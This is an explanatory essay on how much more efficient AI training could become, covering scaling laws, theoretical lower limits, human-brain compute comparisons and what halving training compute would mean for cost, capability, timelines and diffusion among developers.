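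*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves an upper limit on how much earlier data can speed up a learner. The logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest program that could generate the data. With a 20-bit program, the speed-up is at most about a millionfold. The shortest program that could generate human writing is surely far longer, so the limit for language is too high to be useful.

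### Optimal for what purpose

The optimum also depends on what the developer wants to minimise. To work out how much longer to train a model that many people will use, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the loss the model must reach and minimise the compute for training and use together:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Here T is the number of tokens the finished model will process over its lifetime.

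In the main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained with the best split of compute between model size and text, and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer instead saves 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in use and adds about 0.7 × 10^22 in training, so total compute falls by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of total compute. The optimum changes little when expected use is low. At 100 billion tokens, the best replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model has 6 billion parameters.

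These savings are probably somewhat overstated. Sardana and colleagues used DeepMind's published constants. When they trained 47 models of their own, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, they found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios exaggerate the benefit of extra text, although the loss kept falling at every ratio they tried. A developer also has to guess before training a model how popular it will be.

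The optimum moves further if the model gets several attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixes one budget for training and another for using the model, so a smaller model gets more attempts. A 1-billion-parameter model can make 70 attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would succeed 97% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure. The paper allows for this, and the best model in its fits is still much smaller, and trained on far more text, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The fitted models all had under a billion parameters. The paper also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so its advice applies only where something can pick out the correct answer.

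A shortage of text also changes the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. Running the middle layers repeatedly with the same parameters worked better than adding parameters, and it matched the best larger model with 2.2 times less compute. With fresh text, repeating layers was not worth the extra compute.

### Floors from loss and memory

The irreducible loss, E, is an estimated lower limit on loss, not on compute. Another method might get close to E with a thousandth of today's compute. It might even reach a loss below E, because E comes from a fit to one family of networks.

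Facts set a firmer limit. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so it has to read it and store it. In a 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much a model can store. They trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen birthdays and employers, which let them calculate how many bits of information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They still stored about 2 bits when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. Since 8 bits of memory can't hold more than 8 bits of knowledge, no method could store more than four times as much in the same space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

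Models therefore use their memory fairly efficiently, but they need a very large number of exposures to fill it. A learner with perfect memory would need to see a random fact only once. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain about 20 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If each pass over that text counted as one exposure to each fact, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 1,000 passes and about 10^24 FLOP to store it all. A 14-billion-parameter model could do it in 100 passes with a fifth of the compute, but would store half as much per parameter. Writing 14 billion bits to a disk takes on the order of 10^10 elementary operations. A disk can't answer questions or predict text, but the need to store facts evidently sets a minimum some 13 orders of magnitude below the compute these training methods use.

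The same experiments show how much a little prior knowledge can help. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With a special token in front of the useful text, it stored half as much.

### Whether the data fixes the exponent

Several theories derive the exponent of the scaling law from properties of the training data. If they are right, better recipes can shift the curve but not change its slope, so no recipe's advantage will grow with compute.

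Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat training as drawing a map of a surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways the data can vary. A network with N parameters divides the surface into about N patches, whose width shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error within a patch grows as the square of its width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Halving the loss therefore takes about 6 times as many parameters when d = 10 and about 1,000 times as many when d = 40. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, likewise finds that the exponent depends on the data distribution when performance is limited by how finely the network can resolve the data.

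*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from separate skills instead of a smooth surface and assumes that a network learns the most frequently used skills first. If a skill's frequency falls as a power of its rank, the loss from the skills not yet learned also follows a power law, and the frequencies determine its exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both accounts as limiting cases of one model.

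The most direct test on text is in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). It measures how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. From these two statistics alone it predicts how the loss falls with more data, and the predictions match small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. *Neural Scaling Universality* counters that such statistics give exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which fit early training, while the exponent later in training is closer to one third. Halving the data penalty takes 8 times as much text with an exponent of one third, compared with 40 to 140 times as much with the lower exponents.

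Other results make it doubtful that data alone is responsible. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds power laws even when a network learns random walks on graphs whose structure has none. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), changing the optimizer in a skill-based model changes the predicted exponent for training steps, though the skills stay the same. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes networks that predict forces between atoms. Their exponents improve when the design includes another piece of prior knowledge, the rule that rotating a molecule rotates the forces.

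Even a proof that the data determines the exponent wouldn't establish a minimum amount of compute. These theories describe networks that learn from randomly drawn examples, and two training recipes with the same exponent can still differ in compute by any constant factor.

### Recipes and data that steepen the curve

Chen and colleagues provide the best recent experimental evidence that a recipe can change the exponent for language models. They start with a shallow network and, between half and four fifths of the way through training, copy its middle layers to make it deeper. They also reset the scale of the signal between groups of layers and add back the output of the first group. They argue that a network learns simple patterns first and can't yet use much depth, so early training of a deep network wastes compute.

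The combined gain over a standard Transformer rose from 1.30× at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55× at 10^20. A model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest budget used for the fit, did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted. On a second corpus, the projected gain is 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP. But the exponent is only about 4% higher than the standard Transformer's, whereas the Transformer's is roughly 40% higher than the LSTM's. Chen and colleagues also didn't train a standard model at the largest budget for comparison. Slightly poorer tuning of the standard model at the larger sizes could produce a similar pattern, though this is less likely because retuning the other settings changed their gains by at most 3%.

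The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched a published score for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with about one-twentieth of the compute. Chen and colleagues call this comparison only indicative, because the data and the evaluation differ. They estimate that the new design accounts for only 1.8× at that budget, so most of the 20× saving must come from other sources.

*Neural Scaling Universality* predicts that changes of this kind should affect only the coefficients, because the exponents come from general features of the network, such as the function that turns its outputs into probabilities. Under both accounts, reusing the same layers doesn't change the exponent. They differ on whether deepening the network during training changes it, and a 4% difference measured over two orders of magnitude is too small to decide between them.

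Choosing the data could help far more, at least in theory. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple "student" classifier that learns to imitate a "teacher" classifier. With random examples, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to their number, because most new examples add little new information. If the student trains only on the hardest examples, those nearest the teacher's dividing line between classes, its error can fall exponentially. This requires selecting an ever-smaller share of an ever-larger pool of examples, because keeping a fixed share eventually brings back the slower power-law decline. Image classifiers showed signs of the faster decline in experiments.

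The ideal version ranks examples by their distance from the teacher's dividing line, but a learner that already knew this line would not need training, so practical methods have to estimate the ranking. Of the ten that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet, most did poorly, and the best took a great deal of compute. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples one by one generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, the range where the theory predicts the largest gains.

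Training on fewer examples also doesn't reduce compute proportionally, because a model has to score the whole pool to select them. Scoring a token takes only a forward pass, which is a third of the compute of training on it. If the scoring model is as large as the one being trained and keeps a third of the text, scoring uses as much compute as training. With a scoring model 100 times smaller, this happens when it keeps one token in 300. Since the exponential decline requires ever stricter selection, scoring would eventually take most of the compute.

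### When computation is the obstacle

Some tasks need very little data but an enormous amount of computation. In the sparse parity problem, a learner sees random strings of bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even, and has to find those positions. With 1,000 bits and 10 secret positions, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of positions. Each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so fewer than 100 examples are enough to identify the right one.

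The right ten positions are hard to find because a guess with nine of them correct predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so the learner gets no sign that it is close. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that methods which learn only from noisy averages over the data need on the order of n^k queries, here 10^30. This kind of limit also applies to gradient descent with noise, whatever the network's architecture, and gradient descent is the basis of neural network training.

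If every label is correct, however, a learner can treat each example as a linear equation and solve the equations by elimination, which takes about 1,000 examples and 10^9 steps. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on small versions of the problem and found that the networks needed close to the minimum number of steps for averaging methods. For long strings with correct labels, those networks would still be far slower than elimination.

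Elimination fails if even a small share of the labels is wrong. Researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Nobody has proved this, though some encryption schemes rely on it. Some text is similarly hard to learn. A page that prints a message beside its encrypted form is fully predictable to someone with the key, but no learner could find the key in a feasible amount of time. The lowest loss that any learner can reach in practice is therefore higher than the information in the text alone would imply.

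The method that needs the least data can be useless as a guide to using the least compute. Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, makes nearly ideal use of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and averages their predictions using those weights. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the data, the method's total excess loss never exceeds about 1,000 bits, however long the data continues. But no computer can carry it out, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce output and which run forever. Even a version limited to programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen letters of text, would take too much compute. There are about 10^30 such programs, and running each for a single step would take some 10,000 times more operations than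 Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

For language models, the only floor on compute that follows directly from these arguments is roughly the compute needed to read whatever text the learner needs and store the facts in it. That is a few operations per token, while Chinchilla used about 420 billion. Nobody knows of a method anywhere near the floor, so the gap is not an estimate of waste. The lack of a higher floor is only weak evidence that such a method exists, because mathematicians have rarely managed to prove that a general computer needs much longer than it takes to read the input, even for problems that almost everyone considers hard.

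## The human brain as a yardstick

Since theory gives no useful minimum for the compute that a capable learner needs, people often estimate the remaining room for improvement from a learner that already exists. The argument from the human brain has five steps:

1. A computer performing about 10^15 FLOP per second could do what a human brain does.
2. A person has about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, in which to become an expert, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP.
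3. Developers train frontier models with far more than that.
4. The person and the model end up about equally able.
5. So some method can produce that ability with far less compute than developers use now.

The first figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Over the range from 10^13 to 10^17, a lifetime of computation comes to between 10^22 FLOP, about a sixtieth of what it took to train Chinchilla, and 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times what Chinchilla took.

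### How large the gap is

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that training could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. A future model would need to gain 5 orders of magnitude to match the brain's efficiency, and another 4 to 10 could be possible beyond that. The estimate of 12 is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 15.

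The first five depend on Forethought's assumption that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 in training compute by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. That gives a training run of 10^29 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. GPT-5 broke the pattern within months. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, each earlier GPT generation took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to keep up. Epoch AI believes that it took less compute than GPT-4.5.

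A training run of 10^29 FLOP is still a long way off. In Epoch AI's projection of what chip production might allow by 2030, a run of this size is at the low end of the range and would take about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, one of the largest, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s.

xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run with a published compute estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known in September 2026. Epoch AI based the estimate on its reading of xAI's public statements, which it calls vague, and on its guess that the run took 246 million H100-hours. The estimate is about 500 times the human-brain yardstick of 10^24 FLOP, a difference of 2.7 orders of magnitude.

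No comparable estimate has appeared for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers each developer's total computing capacity but doesn't divide it into training runs. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, shows no such estimate from November or early December. Informal guesses for the largest 2026 models are around 10^27 FLOP, which would only double the gap.

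| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of a lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s | At 10^13 FLOP/s | At 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.6 | 59 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9 | 940 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Forethought's assumed GPT-6 | 10^29 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |

Epoch AI labels the figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

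With Grok 4 in place of the assumed GPT-6, Forethought's midpoint falls from 12 orders of magnitude to just under 10. Forethought had reason to use a future model, because it wanted to know how far future AI could still improve. But using more compute doesn't make a training method worse. The extra factor of 200 counts as waste only if a model trained with 200 times Grok 4's compute would be no more capable than a person. Forethought assumes something close to this when it treats each of GPT-6's computations as equal in value to one of the brain's.

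### What a brain FLOP means

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match what the brain can do, without assuming that neurons themselves do floating-point arithmetic. His main method is to add up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's signalling in enough detail to match its performance. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, so 10^15 FLOP per second allows ten operations per synapse per second. He also scales up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper bound.

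None of these methods finds the minimum compute a task needs. Simulating a person who spends ten seconds on a multiplication would take 10^16 FLOP by this estimate, while a computer can do the multiplication with one FLOP. For tasks where a much more direct method exists, the brain figure is far too high, and the possible saving is larger than the argument suggests. The figure could also be too low if brain cells compute more than the standard account of their signalling includes. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number stronger, but he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. Within the range he considers plausible, the factor of 500 for Grok 4 could be anything from 5 to 50,000.

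### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain is the product of long evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. If evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, a lifetime of learning is only fine-tuning, and the 10^24 FLOP figure leaves out most of the compute.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, replies that the genome is too small to contain a pretrained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion letters has four possible values, or two bits. Storing one bit for every synapse would take more than 12,000 gigabytes. In Patel's view, evolution found something like good settings and a good loss function, and each brain still has to learn its parameters from experience.

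This is a good argument against stored knowledge, but a short piece of information can save an enormous amount of compute. In the sparse parity problem, 78 bits are enough to specify the ten secret positions, while a learner that had to try every possible set would have more than 10^23 to try. An inborn tendency to attend to voices and faces might also take few bits to specify but have taken a great deal of compute to find.

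Whether to count evolution's compute depends on what the learner is allowed to know beforehand. The usual compute figure for a training run leaves out the experiments used to develop the training method, so it is fair to leave evolution out of the brain's total as well. The objection weakens the practical conclusion more, because even if an efficient method exists, evolution may have needed a vast search to find it, and developers might too.

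Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so many examples after pretraining, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. But evolution also shaped that person's brain for learning, so this reply doesn't remove evolution's advantage from the comparison either.

### How much one model knows

People and AI models are hard to compare as learners because they are good at different things. A frontier model can answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, which nobody could learn to do in 30 years. Training Grok 4 took as much compute as the human brain uses in 500 lifetimes, so if the model had the abilities of 500 different specialists, it might seem to learn as efficiently as a person.

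Some of the gap would remain, because specialists have much of their education in common. Suppose all 500 shared the same first 20 years and then trained separately for ten. A learner that went through the shared years only once would need 5,020 years of learning, or about 167 lifetimes of 30 years each. Grok 4 would then have used about three times as much compute as the brain's method, rather than 500 times. These numbers are invented, but the comparison depends heavily on how many people's abilities the model has, which nobody has measured.

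Breadth also doesn't make up for every weakness. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capability index. None met its standard for employees. If today's training methods could reach that standard only with far more compute than Grok 4 had, the gap for this kind of work is larger than 500-fold.

### Whether the brain's method suits digital chips

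Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and he warns that these are often the bottleneck. The brain stores what it has learned in the same place it computes, but a chip has to fetch parameters from memory. Developers keep the chip busy by using each fetched parameter on many tokens at once.

A brain-like learner with a single stream of experience would do far fewer operations with each parameter it fetched from memory. At one byte per synapse, its parameters would fill 100 terabytes, and the machine might have to read all of them every second to do only ten operations with each. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into a memory limit when he simulated a brain. He had no room to store its synaptic weights, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

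Time is another difficulty, because the brain's method would have to run 120 times faster than it does in a person to fit 30 years of experience into a three-month training run. Developers normally shorten a run by processing larger batches in parallel, but that might not work for a learner that needs each lesson before it can understand the next.

Digital networks also have advantages. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden point out that signals in the brain travel slowly, that a synapse can respond only to nearby activity, and that the brain can't reuse one set of parameters in several places. Digital networks don't have to share these limits, so the best method for chips may be quite unlike the brain's, and better. That is plausible, but it weakens the original argument, because the success of the brain's method on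 its own hardware is only indirect evidence that a different method would need as little compute on chips.

### Less data doesn't always mean less compute

The gap in data is much wider than the gap in compute. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 160,000 times the number of words in Patel's estimate. Reinforcement learning also uses practice inefficiently. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

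Children learn from more than words. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood, which would reduce the gap with V4 Pro to somewhere between a hundredfold and a few thousandfold. He doubts that this extra data matters much, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. But this shows only that no single sense is essential, since blind and deaf children still learn through their other senses.

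Children also choose some of their own examples, as when a child drops a cup to see what happens, and chosen examples can teach more than random ones. This objection is harder to sustain for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and even if all of the previous 16 years count as training data, Patel estimates that the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

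Size might explain some of the difference, since larger networks learn more from each token and the brain has more synapses than any known model has parameters. Under the scaling law, though, this effect is limited. At the best split of compute, the penalties for limited size and limited text are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so its text penalty could roughly double without raising the loss. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366, the text penalty doubles when the amount of text falls about sevenfold. Patel gets about tenfold from the original constants. Both figures are far smaller than 160,000, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

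A learner that needed as little data as a person would not necessarily reduce compute by the same factor, because total compute is the number of examples multiplied by the compute used on each. By the age of 18, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second has performed about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 × 10^15 for each word it has heard or read. Training V4 Pro took about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The person needed 160,000 times fewer words but used roughly 10,000 times as much compute on each, so the person's total compute was only about 16 times lower.

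Chinchilla illustrates this even better. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain as a network with 10^14 parameters that processes one piece of data a second for 30 years. The 6ND shortcut then gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly what Chinchilla took. Chinchilla had about 1,400 times fewer parameters and trained on about 1,400 times as many pieces of data. In this rough comparison, the brain's larger size lets it learn from less data but doesn't reduce the compute it needs.

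Developers make the same exchange when they repeat, rewrite or filter scarce text, because each of these takes extra compute for every original word.

### Going beyond the brain

More than half of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude are beyond the brain's efficiency. That portion comes from work by Davidson and Houlden, who list seven ways to improve on human learning and guess a range for each.

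| Source of improvement | Guessed gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10× to 100,000× | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3× to 300× | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining what makes some people more able than others | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |
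| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3× to 30× | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3× to 10× | 0.5 to 1 |

Multiplying the low guesses gives 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. The midpoint of the resulting range is 7, which is most of the total of 12 and an even larger share of the total based on Grok 4's compute, which is just under 10.

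The largest gain depends on the claim that the brain is undertrained. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network the size of the brain would get 2 × 10^15 pieces of data, while a person gets about 10^9. Davidson and Houlden calculate that, if the rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a saving in that range, about 50,000-fold.

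But the same formula implies that a model with 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens would match a human brain using less compute. Models of that size and training perform far below human experts, so the formula evidently doesn't describe how brains learn, and the 50,000-fold saving has no good basis. Davidson and Houlden allow for a different scaling law by starting their range at tenfold. They also argue that animals don't live long enough to keep learning for thousands of years. This biological argument makes some gain from more data likely but doesn't establish its size.

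The low estimates for the two other gains from data are easier to believe. People spend at most eight hours a day on focused learning, and an excellent teacher can make those hours more productive. But these gains overlap, since removing irrelevant lessons is one way to improve the data. The gains from a better algorithm and freedom from physical constraints also overlap. The estimate for human variation roughly equates a doubling of lifetime computation with about 30 IQ points, so 100 points correspond to about ten times the computation. Better coordination could make a team of AI systems more capable, but it wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train any of them.

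Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, rather than how much compute could be saved at the same capability. They think the limit on that saving could be much smaller, because nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses for one forward pass.

The 12 orders of magnitude can't be an estimate of how far the compute needed to match today's models could fall. Applied to a fixed capability, the range would reach seven to ten orders of magnitude below a human lifetime. Seven orders below is 10^17 FLOP, which is 100 seconds of brain activity and the smallest budget in Patel and Han's experiments. Ten orders below is 10^14 FLOP, or a tenth of a second. The factor of about 500 between Grok 4 and a human lifetime is more relevant, though it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, even before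 allowing for the model's greater breadth.

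## What halving the compute for equal performance would mean

Nobody knows whether training could become hundreds of times more efficient, but developers regularly find much smaller savings. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly discovers changes that multiply what its compute can do, often by about 1.2, sometimes by about 2 and very occasionally by about 10. If a twofold improvement works equally well at every scale, it halves the compute needed for equal performance. The developer can then train the same model for less, train a better model on the same budget, or reach its next target sooner. A single run can't deliver all three benefits in full, but the developer can use the improvement in every later run and choose a different benefit each time.

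### A smaller bill

The new method halves compute only for the training stage it affects. Halving pretraining compute lowers the total by a quarter if pretraining takes half of all training compute, and by a tenth if it takes a fifth.

The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million, so halving the compute would have saved about $3 million. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and says developers use most of their chips for research and for models they don't release.

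A better recipe can make that research cheaper too. OpenAI pointed out in 2020 that it lets researchers run more experiments with the same time and money. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's projected costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute. Halving that $4.1 billion would have saved about $2 billion, or a fifth of the company's costs. The real saving would be smaller, because some experiments, such as testing how a recipe behaves at 10^22 FLOP, take the same amount of compute however good the recipe is.

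The finished model may also be cheaper to run. If compute is split in the best way between model size and the amount of training text, halving it gives a model with about 30% fewer parameters, which uses about 30% less compute for each token it generates. For a popular model, this saving could exceed the saving on training.

### A better model

A developer that keeps its budget gains as much as if it had doubled its compute. Under the scaling law, reducible loss falls to 2^(−γ) of its old value. The reduction is about 6% with the exponent γ of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models, 10% with the 0.154 implied by DeepMind's constants as first published, and 12% with the corrected value of 0.178. Chinchilla's reducible loss is only about 0.16, so even the 12% reduction would lower its loss by less than 0.02.

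A change that small can still matter. By the corrected formula, the best split of compute between model size and training data would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute that Gopher used. Switching from Gopher's split to Chinchilla's therefore halved the compute needed for equal loss, though the switch probably explains only part of Chinchilla's 7.6-point advantage on MMLU.

On the broader benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, doubling compute adds about 0.12 (k × ln 2, using their average k of 0.168), which is a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

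Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the scale as its Capabilities Index, which is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Halving the compute needed for equal performance corresponds to about 3 points on the index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, so 3 points is about the size of the gaps between leading models.

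A gain of 3 index points raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. According to Epoch AI, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on a benchmark with a steep curve and about 35 on one with a shallow curve. A 3-point gain would therefore raise a score of 50% to about 65% on the first and about 56% on the second.

Comparing scores directly with compute suggests slightly smaller gains. Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and about 17 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. On the same trend, a doubling would add about 4 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on MATH. These are older results from many developers, and differences between their training recipes affect the trend.

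Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. By their formula, the extra 0.12 makes the time horizon about 1.5 times as long, for example increasing it from one hour to about an hour and a half.

These conversions are rough. The difference in k between the LLaMA families is enough by itself to change the estimated gain from about 2 index points to 4. None of those models had the reasoning training that developers now add after pretraining, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for models that have had it. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for models such as o1 and o3 are also about 3 to 5 points wide, so an outsider might not be able to detect a halving from one model's score.

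### A few months' lead

The same gain can be expressed as the number of months the developer would otherwise have waited for it. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles in 12 × ln 2/ln g months. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, cites past growth of 4.5× a year in the training compute of frontier models and forecasts about 3.5×. It also includes a guess that better recipes were contributing about 4.5× a year, for a combined growth in effective compute of 16× a year.

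| Source of growth | Growth per year | What a halving is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Larger compute budgets | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Larger compute budgets | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Better recipes | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Better recipes | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Both together | 16× | 3 months |

A developer whose compute budget grows fivefold a year could get the same improvement without the new recipe by waiting about five months. With a fixed budget, it would have to wait for other recipe improvements, which would take about eight months if efficiency rose 3× a year, or four months at 10×. In a race between developers, rivals' budgets and recipes both improve, so a halving is worth a lead of about three months.

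The Capabilities Index gives a similar figure. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a halving, at 3 points, equals about two and a half months of progress. Models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year, so for them a halving equals about half a year of progress.

A single halving makes every later model arrive earlier by this interval but doesn't speed up later progress. The interval is longer when progress is slower. Redwood Research expects the growth of training compute to slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reach their limits. If training compute then only doubled each year, a halving would be equivalent to a full year of growth.

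The developer can also finish the run sooner, so a four-month run would take two months on the same chips. Redwood Research argues that long runs are a bigger disadvantage when training methods improve quickly, because improvements discovered after a run starts usually come too late for the model being trained.

### Who else can train the model

A halving also lets more developers afford a given model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it takes less investment. The performance effect is that developers who could already reach that level can go beyond it, because the same investment buys more performance. Their analysis covers cheaper hardware as well as better training methods. Together, these cut the cost of training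 an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Suppose a capability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with current training methods, and three developers have 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP available. Halving the compute needed lets the largest developer achieve it. The middle one needs a 20-fold saving, or between four and five halvings, and the smallest needs a 200-fold saving, or nearly eight. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, the middle developer can achieve the capability about two years after the largest, and the smallest about two years after that. At the 60× a year that MIRI estimated for catch-up progress, each delay shrinks to about seven months.

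By then the largest developer has a better model. If all three keep their budgets and share every improvement, the largest always has ten times the effective compute of the middle one. Using the average k from Ho and colleagues, that is a constant lead of about 0.39 on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini. The ratio of the two models' reducible losses also stays the same, but the absolute difference shrinks. Whether the middle developer is catching up therefore depends on which of these measures better reflects what users care about.

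Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions that change this outcome. On a task with a performance ceiling, smaller developers do catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and better training methods can hardly improve on that. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a slightly better model may win most of the time, so a small lead can be very valuable. Large developers have also increased their budgets faster than others, which widens their lead.

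The lead also grows if a developer keeps its new recipe secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A secret method that halves the compute makes its owner's models better or cheaper, while everyone else has to wait until the method leaks or someone rediscovers it. Distillation narrows the lead, and small developers can also avoid the training cost by downloading an existing model's weights or paying to use the model.

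Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same way, appearing first in the largest developers' models and later in those of many others. The interval gives governments and companies time to prepare defences, for example by using the stronger model to find software flaws before attackers can. Faster efficiency gains shorten that interval. In biology, where attack may be easier than defence, a lead in model quality may not be enough.

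### Legal thresholds counted in FLOP

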